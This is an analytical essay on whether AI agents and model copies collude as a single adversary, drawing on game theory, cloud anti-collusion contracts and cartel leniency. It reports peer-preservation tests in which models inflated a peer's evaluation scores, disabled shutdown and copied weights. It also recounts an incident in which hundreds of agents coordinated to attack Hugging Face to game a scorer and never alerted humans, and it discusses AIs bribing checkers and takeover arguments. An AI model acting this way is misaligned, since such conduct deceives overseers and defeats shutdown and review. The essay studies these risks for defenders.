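In theory, the merged attacker could do all of these things too, as long as it is trying to maximise a loss that counts every harm. It could charge two bribes, threaten the same hospital twice or empty the lake. In the last row of the permit table, for example, an official who refuses everyone does more harm than any combination of greedy ones.

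In practice, testers usually play a thief or a spy who wants to stay hidden. An example with invented figures shows what this can miss when there are rivals. An intruder in a company's network can either skim $5,000 a month unnoticed or encrypt everything today and collect a $50,000 ransom. Skimming will bring in $60,000 over a year, so an intruder who is alone will stay hidden, and the company will lose $60,000.

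Now the intruder finds traces of somebody else in the network. If the other one encrypts the files first, the skimming ends. Suppose this would happen before the intruder had taken anything. If the chance of it is more than one in six, waiting is worth less than five-sixths of $60,000, or $50,000, so the intruder does better to encrypt today. If the shutdown costs the company another $200,000, its total loss is $250,000.

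Together, the criminals have taken less than one patient intruder would have, but the company has lost more than four times as much. A team of testers told to steal as much as possible without being caught would have reported $60,000.

Rivalry can also help the company here. A rushed attack is easier to notice, and an intruder who encrypts the company's data today can't keep copying customer records for another year. If losing those records would hurt the company more than a shutdown, the race may do less harm than a patient thief would. Testers who simulate only the patient thief won't find out which does more harm.

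*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose results depend heavily on what the testers count. The researchers gave harmful tasks to a single AI agent and to teams of agents built from the same model. Their threat model has one malicious user, who types in the task and can't alter the agents. The agents have no competing goals, so the experiment tests an attacker with one plan.

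Teams of agents were usually easier to misuse than single agents. On tasks in a web browser, a single agent using GPT-4o completed 10 percent of the harmful requests. When a planning agent split the work between two specialists, the team completed 38 percent. A specialist receives only an instruction to click or type something, which looks harmless by itself. But when a single assistant reported back to the planner after every step, the team completed only 3 percent.

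Hagag and colleagues counted completed tasks separately from cases where an agent did something harmful but didn't finish. On 44 harmful desktop computer tasks, the two counts support opposite conclusions.

| GPT-4o on 44 desktop tasks | Harmful task completed | Harmful action, task not completed | Any harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Planner with four specialists | 4 | 3 | 7 |

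The single agent looks safer than the team if we count completed tasks, which are what the malicious user cares about, but less safe if we count harmful actions of any kind. There are too few cases to tell which is better, and an unfinished attack often does less damage than a finished one. But a company that records only whether the attacker succeeded will miss 8 of the 10 cases in which the single agent did something harmful. Rivals who interrupt one another would presumably leave many attacks unfinished.

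The other common omission is harm to people outside the company. A company that counts only its own losses would leave out the clinics that couldn't get paid and the diners who couldn't get a table. Attackers who are fighting each other have even less reason than a careful thief to spare outsiders, so the omission probably matters more when attackers are divided.

A company could partly address the problem by telling its testers to cause as much damage as they can, whether or not a rational criminal would want to. That gives a better estimate of the upper limit on harm, but it may not help much in choosing a defence. In the permit example, a government might let both offices issue both permits, so that competing officials have to undercut each other. An attacker who controls both offices and wants only to do harm would refuse everyone with or without this reform, so the shopkeepers' loss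 would stay at 0.5. With two greedy officials, the reform reduces the loss from 0.44 to zero.

Testers can examine this difference by working as rivals. The company could hire two teams, give each its own target and pay only the one that reaches its target first. It should count everything that breaks, including during attacks that neither team finishes. Two teams can't represent every rivalry, but the test would include the race to encrypt the files, which a single team trying to stay hidden has no reason to start.

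## Do copies of one AI model act as a single adversary?

Whether the company's testers should play the coder and the reviewer as one team or as two rivals depends partly on how the two would treat each other. The reviewer's job is to find fault with the coder's work, so they may not conspire, even though they are copies of the same model and might seem the most likely pair to do so.

Copies could end up acting together by communicating, by reasoning alike, or by wanting the same outcome. Suppose the coder hides a backdoor in an update. If the copies can communicate, the coder can leave a note asking the reviewer to approve it. If they reason alike, the coder may not need a note, because the reviewer could recognise the odd code as something it would have written itself and guess its purpose. If they want the same outcome, each may work towards it without thinking about the other. For example,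 both might quietly weaken the tests that the company uses to decide whether to replace their model. Blocking communication between the copies would prevent only the first kind of cooperation.

Identical weights don't guarantee any of this. The weights determine how a copy responds to its input, but the coder and the reviewer have different instructions and have seen different things. They can conflict even if training has given them the same goal. If that goal is "complete my task", the coder will try to get the update into use, while the reviewer will try to catch its flaws. They would work toward the same outcome if the goal were "stop the company from replacing this model". The company can't tell from the shared weights alone which kind of goal the copies have, if they have either.

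### Coordination without communication

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well copies of a model can do by reasoning alike in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. Two copies each saw a table of payoffs and chose an action once, without communicating. Each knew only that the other player was running the same model. In one example, both players gain by choosing the same action, but one prefers A and the other prefers B. If both copies choose A, the one that prefers A gets 3 and the other gets 2, whereas players who randomise independently, as one equilibrium of the game requires, average 1.2 each.

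The researchers tested 13 models and scored each pair from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for what the players would get in equilibrium without coordinating. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly every type of two-player game, and Gemini reached the best joint result in five of the seven types. The other 11 models, which were much smaller, generally did well when copies had to choose the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when copies had to choose different actions.

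Similarity can hurt copies when they need to choose different actions. If each copy independently chooses the first of two actions with probability p, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. The probability is lower when the model strongly favours one action, falling to 18 percent at p = 0.9. To do better than 1/2, the copies need something to tell them apart. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number, but also describe running them as Players 1 and 2. It therefore isn't clear how the stronger models did so much better in these games.

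Many attacks need the copies to take different roles, such as one distracting the guard while the other takes the files. Matching choices can also help the guard. In the two-door game, two copies that both favour door 1 don't need a shared coin, but a guard with access to the same model could ask a third copy which door it would pick.

The experiment also included games between teams of two or three copies, and most of the smaller models did badly. When agents could choose from three actions instead of two, nine of the 11 models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The researchers left Gemini and GPT-5.6 out of the team games because of the cost, so these results don't show whether the strongest models have the same weakness.

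Copies may also have to decide whether to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested nine models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The researchers told the models how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100 percent. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

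| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro | From never at 0 percent similarity to always, with the switch complete somewhere between 60 and 80 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Highest at 80 percent similarity, when it cooperated 70 percent of the time, then back down to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mixed throughout, with a slow rise |

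Each figure comes from ten samples, so the 70 percent for Claude is seven out of ten.

Judging by their written reasoning, the models that cooperated were mostly trying to maximise their own payoff and seldom acted out of concern for the other player. They usually treated their own choice as evidence of what a similar player would choose. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither player's choice causes the other's, but a defender has to plan for what the models do either way.

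Kundu and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this reasoning. Each player assigns a probability b that if it changes strategy, the other will make the same change. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting then expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5, or 5 − 4b. This is no better than the 3 from cooperating when b is at least 1/2, so two players who believe they are at least that similar can keep cooperating without promises or threats.

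For exact copies, b is 1, and in theory they will reach the best result possible when everyone uses the same strategy. Kundu and colleagues add that exact copies are rare in practice, because two agents would need the same instructions and surrounding software as well as the same model. When b is below 1, the theory's guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. With n players, each could fall short of that best result by up to 1 − b^(n−1) of the range between its highest and lowest payoffs. If b is 0.95, that is 5 percent for two players and more than 99 percent for 100. Kundu and colleagues also found cooperation much harder to achieve in experiments with more than two players.

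A model's expectations about the other player seemed to matter more than how similar the two actually were. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Kundu and colleagues also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) as finding that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason in the same way, not on whether the two were the same model. Being the same model may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of cooperation.

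### Models that protect other models

An AI model may also help another model that isn't a copy of itself. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested took steps to protect another model from shutdown. The eight came from several developers and included GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes the tests, in which researchers gave a model a task that would lead to another model's shutdown if completed. They didn't tell it to protect the other model or offer it anything for doing so. Some models inflated the other's evaluation scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. Others changed settings to disable the shutdown, or copied the other model's weights to a different server. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain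 instructed Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown in up to 95 percent of trials and copied the weights in up to 97 percent when dealing with a trusted peer. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* calls it the most aggressive of the models.

The inflated scores should worry the company most, because its reviewer does much the same job as the evaluators in these tests. A model that inflates a different model's scores to save it from shutdown may well do the same for a copy of itself. A reviewer from a different supplier might also inflate scores, so buying one might help less than the company hopes.

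But protecting another model from shutdown is a narrow preference, and two models can share it without having a common plan for anything else. It can also conflict with self-preservation, which all eight models acted on too. If only one of two models could survive, they might disagree about which one, whereas a merged attacker would have no trouble choosing which of its parts to save.

The researchers don't know what causes the behaviour. They told Fortune (2026) that it might reflect "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or something like AI solidarity. Fortune also mentions imitation of human protectiveness in the training data. The cause matters outside the laboratory because a general reluctance to harm other agents might also stop a model from joining an attack on them, while solidarity among AIs might protect only other AIs.

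### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved a large number of copies of an AI model that had become able to communicate with each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the attack over six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

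OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program and had to break into it through one specified flaw, then retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs couldn't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used a message board that one agent had set up, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The coalition therefore included more than one model, though this doesn't seem to have affected cooperation much.

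Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

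So copies that reason alike can spread a mistake as easily as a plan. The usual threat model of a merged attacker, who wants to succeed and knows everything relevant, would have missed the harm in this case. An attacker who wanted to pass the tests and knew how OpenAI scored them would have submitted the flags and left Hugging Face alone.

The agents soon divided up the work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a larger budget for running. While active, this second agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. The agents also had rules for placing a hold on shared resources and vetoing proposals. When one agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and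 the first dropped it.

Running on the same model probably helped the agents communicate. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and suggest that similar models working on similar tasks may share a lot of context. At least two agents also separately thought of creating personal mailboxes on the board.

Some agents gave up their own runs so that others could learn from the results. They carried out experiments that could crash their system or make their task impossible to finish. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and reminded them that they had already seen a flag in a way that would disqualify them. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed because it thought its prospects were already close to zero. Another tried to put off a promised experiment for two hours, but seems to have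 gone ahead after a third agent pressed it to keep its word.

These sacrifices show real concern for the group, but they were often smaller than they look, because many of the agents believed they had little left to lose. A merged attacker would sacrifice any copy whenever the group stood to gain. However, the agent that first suggested one type of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because it decided the risk to its own task was too high.

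### How many agents refused?

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. Many of the other 500 had no chance to take part, because some stopped running before the attack methods spread and others arrived as the attack was winding down. The 500 therefore can't all be counted as refusals.

| Group | Number of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Started on the test | Tens of thousands | Most never used the board, so they had no invitation to accept or refuse |
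| Used the board between 8 and 13 July | About 1,200 | Some left before the attack or arrived after its peak |
| Active as the attack spread, after at least four hours on the board beforehand | 533 | More than 90 percent quickly joined |
| Took part at any time | About 700 | Some may have done so only briefly |

The 533 are the best group for estimating how many agents joined when they could. Fewer than 54 of them didn't join quickly, and even those may have been busy with something else. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that clearly declined, after recognising the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious activity. A few others limited what they would do. For instance, one avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details.

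The 90 percent also isn't an estimate for copies in general, because the agents that found the board had usually been given an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent in the roughly 1,300 transcripts warned a human, though between three and six considered it. Some decided that it wasn't their job, some saw no way to do it and didn't look for one, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

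This is bad news for a company that relies on one copy to report another, but it doesn't quite test that arrangement. Unlike the company's reviewer, these agents had no instructions to look for misconduct and no obvious person to tell.

The investigation gives slight evidence of how well a model checks its own copies. Wijk and colleagues couldn't read all the material themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. They saw no instance of the model lying, and ordinary carelessness could explain the errors, but they couldn't rule out something worse.

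### Where the coordination broke down

The agents often got in one another's way. One found that somebody had overwritten a shared file it had asked others to leave alone, and suspected someone "reckless or malign". Another announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as permission. The agent that sent out many of the assignments thought too much work was being duplicated. Another wrongly predicted when the agents' systems would next restart and told a team to prepare.

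The agents also had trouble verifying one another's identities. One accidentally posted a message under another's name, which triggered an action nobody wanted. Another worried that an agent might do this deliberately, since anyone could use any name on the board. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys and signed 429 messages with them, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The parts of a merged attacker would have no reason to prove their identities to one another.

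Most of these cases look like accidents or agents working at cross purposes. One agent did consider withholding a method from the others so that they wouldn't all use it and prompt someone to fix the weakness. But Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents trying to free-ride, for example by working only on their own task while urging the others to do the research. This apparent lack of free-riding is a stronger sign of unity than the number of messages.

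Uncoordinated use had exposed an earlier group of agents. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests and switched to a fresh version of the service, which erased the messages the agents had left there. No agent was responsible for the total traffic. A single attacker trying to stay hidden would have limited it.

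However, the outage came before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't explain how the attack ended. It didn't prevent the attack either, since OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July and agents were communicating again the next day. It is also unclear whether the agents were trying to stay hidden from people. They worked hard to fool the scorer, but the investigators found little reasoning about how to avoid human attention.

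The end of the attack doesn't show whether the coalition would have lasted. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 identified in the analysis as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### A common aim or many similar ones?

To learn why agents joined the attack, the investigators used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

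| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To see what was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

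Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, so small differences between the rows mean little. But nearly all the agents were looking for something that would help with a problem of their own, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others.

These agents could cooperate without a common aim. Each was trying to pass its own test, nearly all faced the same obstacle, and a trick for fooling the scorer would have worked for all of them. An agent lost nothing by sharing such a trick, because one agent's pass didn't stop another from passing. If only the first agent to finish could have passed, the same goal would have made them rivals, and the incident can't show whether they would still have shared what they knew.

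The opposite view also has some support. A wider search of the transcripts found many cases in which an agent helped others without benefiting its own task, and in the self-risking experiments, helping sometimes left the agent worse off. If these agents cared only about passing their own tests, we would expect more of them to have held something back.

Training may account for part of this. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent may also have treated an assignment on the board as an instruction, much like a user's request. Either could produce a large, hard-working coalition whose members don't share a long-term aim. The investigation's scope didn't include training, and the investigators couldn't run their own tests because they had no access to the internal model. They also didn't study whether the agents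 would have gone along with something much more harmful.

Even with those gaps, the incident makes broad cooperation among copies a realistic threat. In the experiments with private channels, many agents planned to collude but gained little from it. In this incident, hundreds of agents stole data from a real company, and according to Wijk and colleagues they reached several milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached. But they hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

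How much the company can rely on the reviewer depends largely on whether the coder's and reviewer's goals are compatible. If both could pass an evaluation by using the same trick, the company should expect them to share it and shouldn't count the reviewer as an independent check. The incident is weaker evidence about a reviewer that succeeds only when it catches the coder, because none of the agents on the board had the job of checking the others. The tests in which models had to evaluate a peer are closer to that situation, and they give the company reason to doubt its reviewer, particularly if a negative review could get the coder shut down.

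## What can a defender gain from conflict between adversaries?

The company could trust its reviewer more if the reviewer could succeed only by catching the coder. Theorists have worked out how much conflict between untrusted parties helps in one idealised task, where a checker must verify the claims of someone with far more computing power.

### Two provers and two rivals

The checker, called the verifier, can make random choices but has limited computing time. The untrusted parties, called provers, have unlimited computing power. The verifier questions them and must accept true claims and reject false ones, with a small chance of error. The claims it can check depend on how many provers there are and how they relate to each other.

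| Who answers the questions | What the verifier can check | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| One prover | PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes | Nothing about the prover's honesty |
| Two provers with the same goal | NEXP: problems whose answers have proofs that may be exponentially long | The two can't communicate during the questioning |
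| Two provers on opposite sides | EXP: problems that a computer can solve in exponential time | One side always argues for the truth, and the verifier can hide information from both |

Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXP, and every problem in EXP is also in NEXP. Most theorists believe that each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

Provers who share a goal are useful because the verifier can compare their answers. Suppose they claim that a certain map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the countries on either side. It then picks one of those countries and asks the second prover for its colour.

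If the claim is false, any list of colours the second prover might use gives the same colour to both sides of at least one border. When the verifier picks that border, the first prover has to name two different colours, so it contradicts the list for at least one of the two countries. The verifier has at least an even chance of having asked the second prover about that country. On a map with 100 borders, the provers are caught with a probability of at least 1/200 each round, and their chance of passing 1,000 rounds is below 1 percent.

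A merged prover hears both questions. It can name any two different colours, repeat one of them, and never contradict itself. (For a small map the verifier could just read the whole colouring. The theoretical gain comes from proofs that are far too long to read, which need cleverer checks than this one.)

Rivals are useful for a different reason, which is that their disagreement shows a verifier where to check. Suppose two of them report different results for a computation with a trillion steps. The verifier asks both for the state of the computer halfway through. If they agree, their dispute is about the second half, and if they disagree, it is about the first. Repeating this on the disputed part about 40 times narrows the dispute to a single step, which the verifier can check itself. This version works only if the computer's state is short enough to read. According to *Quantum Interactive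 Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian showed that a verifier with rival provers can handle every problem in EXP, including those where the state is too long to read. Koller and Megiddo showed that it can't handle problems outside EXP.

The gain doesn't come from opposition alone. *Class Description*, a reference list of such classes, notes that the class falls back to PSPACE if the verifier's coin tosses are public. The same happens if each rival speaks only once and at the same time as the other. As far as anyone knows, two liars who share a goal but can't talk to each other help the verifier more than two enemies do.

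If one attacker secretly controls both rivals, they report the same wrong result and the verifier has no dispute to investigate. A method designed for a single prover would have protected the verifier for problems in PSPACE.

### Paying a cloud provider to betray its partner

Real adversaries are seldom exact opposites, so a defender may have to create the conflict. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, designed a way to do this for a client that rents computing power. The client pays two cloud companies for the same computation and compares the answers, but both companies could save money by skipping the work and submitting the same made-up answer.

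Using more clouds would make collusion harder but cost too much. In the examples Dong and colleagues priced, a business saved 50 to 69 percent by moving its computing to the cloud. Two clouds would therefore cost 62 to 100 percent of what the business paid before, and three could cost up to 150 percent. Cryptographic proofs that an answer is correct typically increase the computation needed at least a thousandfold.

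The scheme uses smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold deposits and pay them out automatically. If the two clouds' answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation. Suppose the client pays each cloud $100, the work costs a cloud $80, the third party charges $250, and each cloud puts down a deposit of $400. These figures are invented, but they meet the paper's conditions. A cloud caught giving a wrong answer loses its deposit. If the other cloud was honest, it gets what is left of that deposit after the third party's fee.

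| What the clouds submit | First cloud gains | Second cloud gains |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the correct answer | $20 | $20 |
| Only the first is correct | $170 | −$400 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | $100 | $100 |
| Both give wrong answers that differ | −$400 | −$400 |

Both clouds would earn more by colluding ($100 each) than by being honest ($20 each), but neither can rely on the other to collude, because each does better by being honest whatever the other does. If the second cloud is honest, the first gets $20 for being honest and loses $400 for cheating. If the second submits the agreed wrong answer, the first gets $170 for being honest and only $100 for submitting it too. This works only if the deposit exceeds the cost of the work plus the third party's fee, which total $330 here.

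But the clouds can write a contract of their own. The cloud that proposes the collusion (the leader) offers the other (the follower) a $50 bribe. Each cloud also puts down a second deposit of $600, which goes to the other if it alone breaks the deal. Each cloud's best choice is then to submit the wrong answer, whatever the other does. The leader gets $50 and the follower gets $150.

The client counters by promising a reward to the first cloud that reports the deal. The follower signs the collusion contract, submits the agreed wrong answer, and privately gives the client the right one. It has kept its side of that contract, so its partner can't claim the $600. It loses its $400 deposit with the client and spends $80 on the computation, but receives $650 from the client and keeps the $50 bribe.

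| What happens | Leader gains | Follower gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody proposes collusion | $20 | $20 |
| Both keep the deal | $50 | $150 |
| Follower answers honestly instead | $200 | −$430 |
| Leader answers honestly instead | −$480 | $250 |
| Follower keeps the deal but reports it | −$450 | $220 |

The follower earns $70 more by reporting than by staying silent. The leader can foresee this, so it never proposes the deal, and both clouds do the work. If a cloud did cheat and report, the client would collect $800 in deposits from the cheats and pay the third party $250, leaving $550 toward the $650. The correct answer would therefore cost the client $100 overall. A cloud that makes a false report when both answers are correct loses $250.

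Dong and colleagues proved that the clouds will always act honestly if each makes its best choice at every point, given what it believes. They also ran the contracts on the Ethereum blockchain for less than $1 each in transaction fees. No cloud companies took part in that test, so it isn't evidence about how real ones would behave.

The clouds could still try to rewrite their deal. Dong and colleagues argue that another counter-contract would be pointless, because once the third party checks the work, what a cloud receives depends only on whether it cheated. But this argument covers only the client's payments. Suppose the collusion contract destroyed both $600 deposits whenever the client called in the third party after the clouds had submitted matching answers. The client normally has no reason to do this unless somebody has reported the deal. The follower would then lose $380 by reporting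 instead of gaining $220, so it would stay silent. If the client raised the reward, the clouds could raise their deposits again.

The paper's assumptions exclude this because they allow money to flow only among the parties, and destroyed money goes to nobody. They also exclude outside bribes, such as those from a client's competitor. Dong and colleagues suggest countering such bribes with a larger deposit, but the client would have to know roughly how large the bribes might be.

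None of this helps if one company secretly owns both clouds. That company would gain $200 by cheating quietly and $40 by being honest, and it would lose $230 if one cloud reported the other, so it would cheat and never report. Dong and colleagues reject the merged attacker as a model because companies that collude still look after their own interests. This is reasonable for two competing companies, but the client has to make sure that its clouds really belong to two competing companies.

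### When people are less rational than the theory

In *Divide to Defend*, Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016) studied a game in which two attackers can work alone or collude. If the attackers collude, they earn a bonus and share everything equally. The researchers looked for ways the defender can use each attacker's self-interest to break up the partnership. However, a poacher or a smuggler may not work out their best move as carefully as a company with lawyers and accountants.

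Suppose two poachers hunt in different parts of a reserve. When patrols are spread evenly, each poacher expects to make $10,000 alone, or $12,000 with the bonus for working together, so they collude. The rangers then move some patrols, so that the first poacher expects only $6,000 alone and the second expects $14,000. Together they would still make $24,000, but they would split it equally, so the second poacher prefers to work alone. The rangers have reduced the total loss from $24,000 to $20,000 without hiring anyone. In general, the partnership breaks up when the difference between what the two poachers expect to make alone is more than twice the bonus each would get.

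When about 700 people played the attackers in online experiments, breaking up collusion was harder than this calculation suggests, because some players colluded even though they would have earned more alone. Gholami and colleagues modeled how the players behaved, and patrols based on that model protected the targets better than patrols designed for rational attackers. A defender who relies on conflict between adversaries therefore needs to know how they make decisions as well as what they would gain.

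This result also depends on the poachers splitting the money equally. If the poachers agreed on $15,000 for the second and $9,000 for the first, both would do better than they could alone. Unequal patrols break up the partnership only if the poachers can't agree on unequal shares, and criminals can usually agree on them.

Competition authorities have tried something closer to the reward for reporting a partner. Their leniency programmes are aimed at cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly fix prices or divide up customers. The first member to confess escapes some or all of the punishment. It is hard to tell whether this works, because nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden. A rise in convictions could mean that the authority is catching a larger share of cartels or that more cartels exist.

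Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, avoided this problem by tracking how the number of discoveries changes over time. Suppose there are 100 hidden cartels, the authority finds 10 percent of them a year, and ten new ones form each year. If leniency doubles the rate of discovery, the authority finds 20 in the first year. The stock of hidden cartels then shrinks, and the number of discoveries falls back towards ten a year. It can settle below ten only if fewer cartels are forming. So a jump in discoveries followed by a fall below the old level suggests that leniency both exposes cartels and deters new ones.

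Miller found this pattern in 20 years of American cartel cases, around a 1993 reform that made leniency much easier to get. This is fairly good evidence, though it comes from one reform in one country, and something else may have changed at about the same time. European data up to 2003 showed no clear effect from the European Commission's 1996 programme, but they cover little of the period after an important revision in 2002. In laboratory experiments, leniency has usually led to fewer cartels, although in some experiments the cartels that still formed charged higher prices.

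Firms can also use leniency to protect a cartel. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, analyse firms that fix prices for several products. Linking leniency across products can make conviction more likely in the first product the authority investigates but less likely in later ones. The firms might then form a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product and protect a more valuable one by confessing to it. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that counting confessions as successes can overstate how well a leniency policy works.

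A promise of leniency also gives a firm little reason to confess if it doesn't expect to be caught. If an authority starts relying on confessions and investigates less on its own, firms may become less afraid of being caught and so less likely to confess.

### The police operation against LockBit

LockBit was one of the most active ransomware groups until 2024. Like ALPHV, it worked through affiliates. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from several other countries took control of its systems. They seized servers, froze cryptocurrency accounts and obtained keys that could unlock some victims' files.

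They also tried to damage trust within the group. They took over the website where LockBit threatened to publish stolen data and used it to publish information about LockBit. Affiliates who logged in were told that the police had details of their activity. The police listed the usernames of nearly 200 affiliates and claimed that the group's administrator, known as LockBitSupp, had been in contact with law enforcement. They also reported finding data from victims who had paid LockBit to delete it. In May, they named the administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. LockBitSupp denied being Khoroshev.

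LockBit had a new website within a week and continued to attack. In May, the National Crime Agency said that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent since February, and that the remaining attacks seemed to come from less skilled affiliates.

It is reasonable to credit the operation as a whole with much of that fall, although the figure comes from one of the agencies that carried it out. It is much harder to say how much was due to distrust, because a gang that loses its servers and money would probably carry out fewer attacks even if its members trusted one another. The distrust also had other causes. Two Russian-language crime forums had already banned LockBitSupp in January 2024, before the operation, after a dispute over payment. ALPHV's disappearance in March, apparently with an affiliate's share of the Change Healthcare ransom, gave ransomware affiliates generally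 another reason to be suspicious.

An affiliate who no longer trusts LockBit can also join another group and keep attacking. If some did, the fall in LockBit's attacks overstates the benefit to victims.

### Would advanced AI systems stay divided?

The smart contract defeated the client's first scheme by letting each cloud rely on the other's promise. The dispute about advanced AI is largely about whether AI systems will be able to rely on one another's promises without such a contract.

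Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people could use several untrusted, extremely capable AI systems to check one another. He had in mind systems that answer questions, including questions about how to make AI safe, rather than systems that act freely in the world. He repeated the argument in a 2022 essay and in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025). He claims only that people can arrange AI systems so that collusion fails, not that the systems will never collude. To refute him, a critic would have to show that every arrangement fails to prevent collusion, not just one.

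He lists six conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The example company's coder and reviewer do badly on most of them.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | The company's coder and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Two |
| A plan that survives a defection | A plan that one defector can ruin | The reviewer can ruin the coder's plan |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Same model, perhaps different goals |
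| Free communication | A few controlled channels | Shared logs and code comments |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions with little visibility | New updates every day |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Both can read the logs |

In Drexler's arrangement, several different systems propose answers, and several others act as critics, looking for errors and deception in those answers. Any one critic can expose a bad answer. If each of 20 critics has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 88 percent. If all 20 reason alike and make the same choice, the chance remains 10 percent. So the argument relies heavily on the systems being different. Drexler accepts that copies of one model may have to count as a single source of information.

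Yudkowsky takes the opposite position in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because they could reason about one another's code well enough to verify a promise and humans couldn't.

He gives the example of an AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI, which checks the designs, secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve them. Or the designer could hide in its design the code for a new AI that would divide the universe between the two, in a form that only a superhuman checker would notice. Either offer serves the same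 purpose as the clouds' bribe and deposits.

Two AIs can have conflicting goals and still benefit from cooperating. An AI that wants staples would rather split the universe with another AI than be shut down, even though it would prefer to have all of it. Yudkowsky has said that two AIs might have a reason to betray each other if their goals were exact opposites, but he doubts that anyone could build such a pair with current methods. The result about opposed provers makes the same strong assumption, that whatever one side gains the other loses.

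Suppose the people in charge reward the checker for reporting a bad design. The checker will still approve the design if its chance of getting away with it, multiplied by the value it places on half the universe, exceeds the reward. People can't offer a reward worth half the universe, but Drexler's arrangement can lower the chance of success by using more critics and fewer channels. It also uses systems that answer one question at a time and have no lasting goals, which may place no value on the universe at all.

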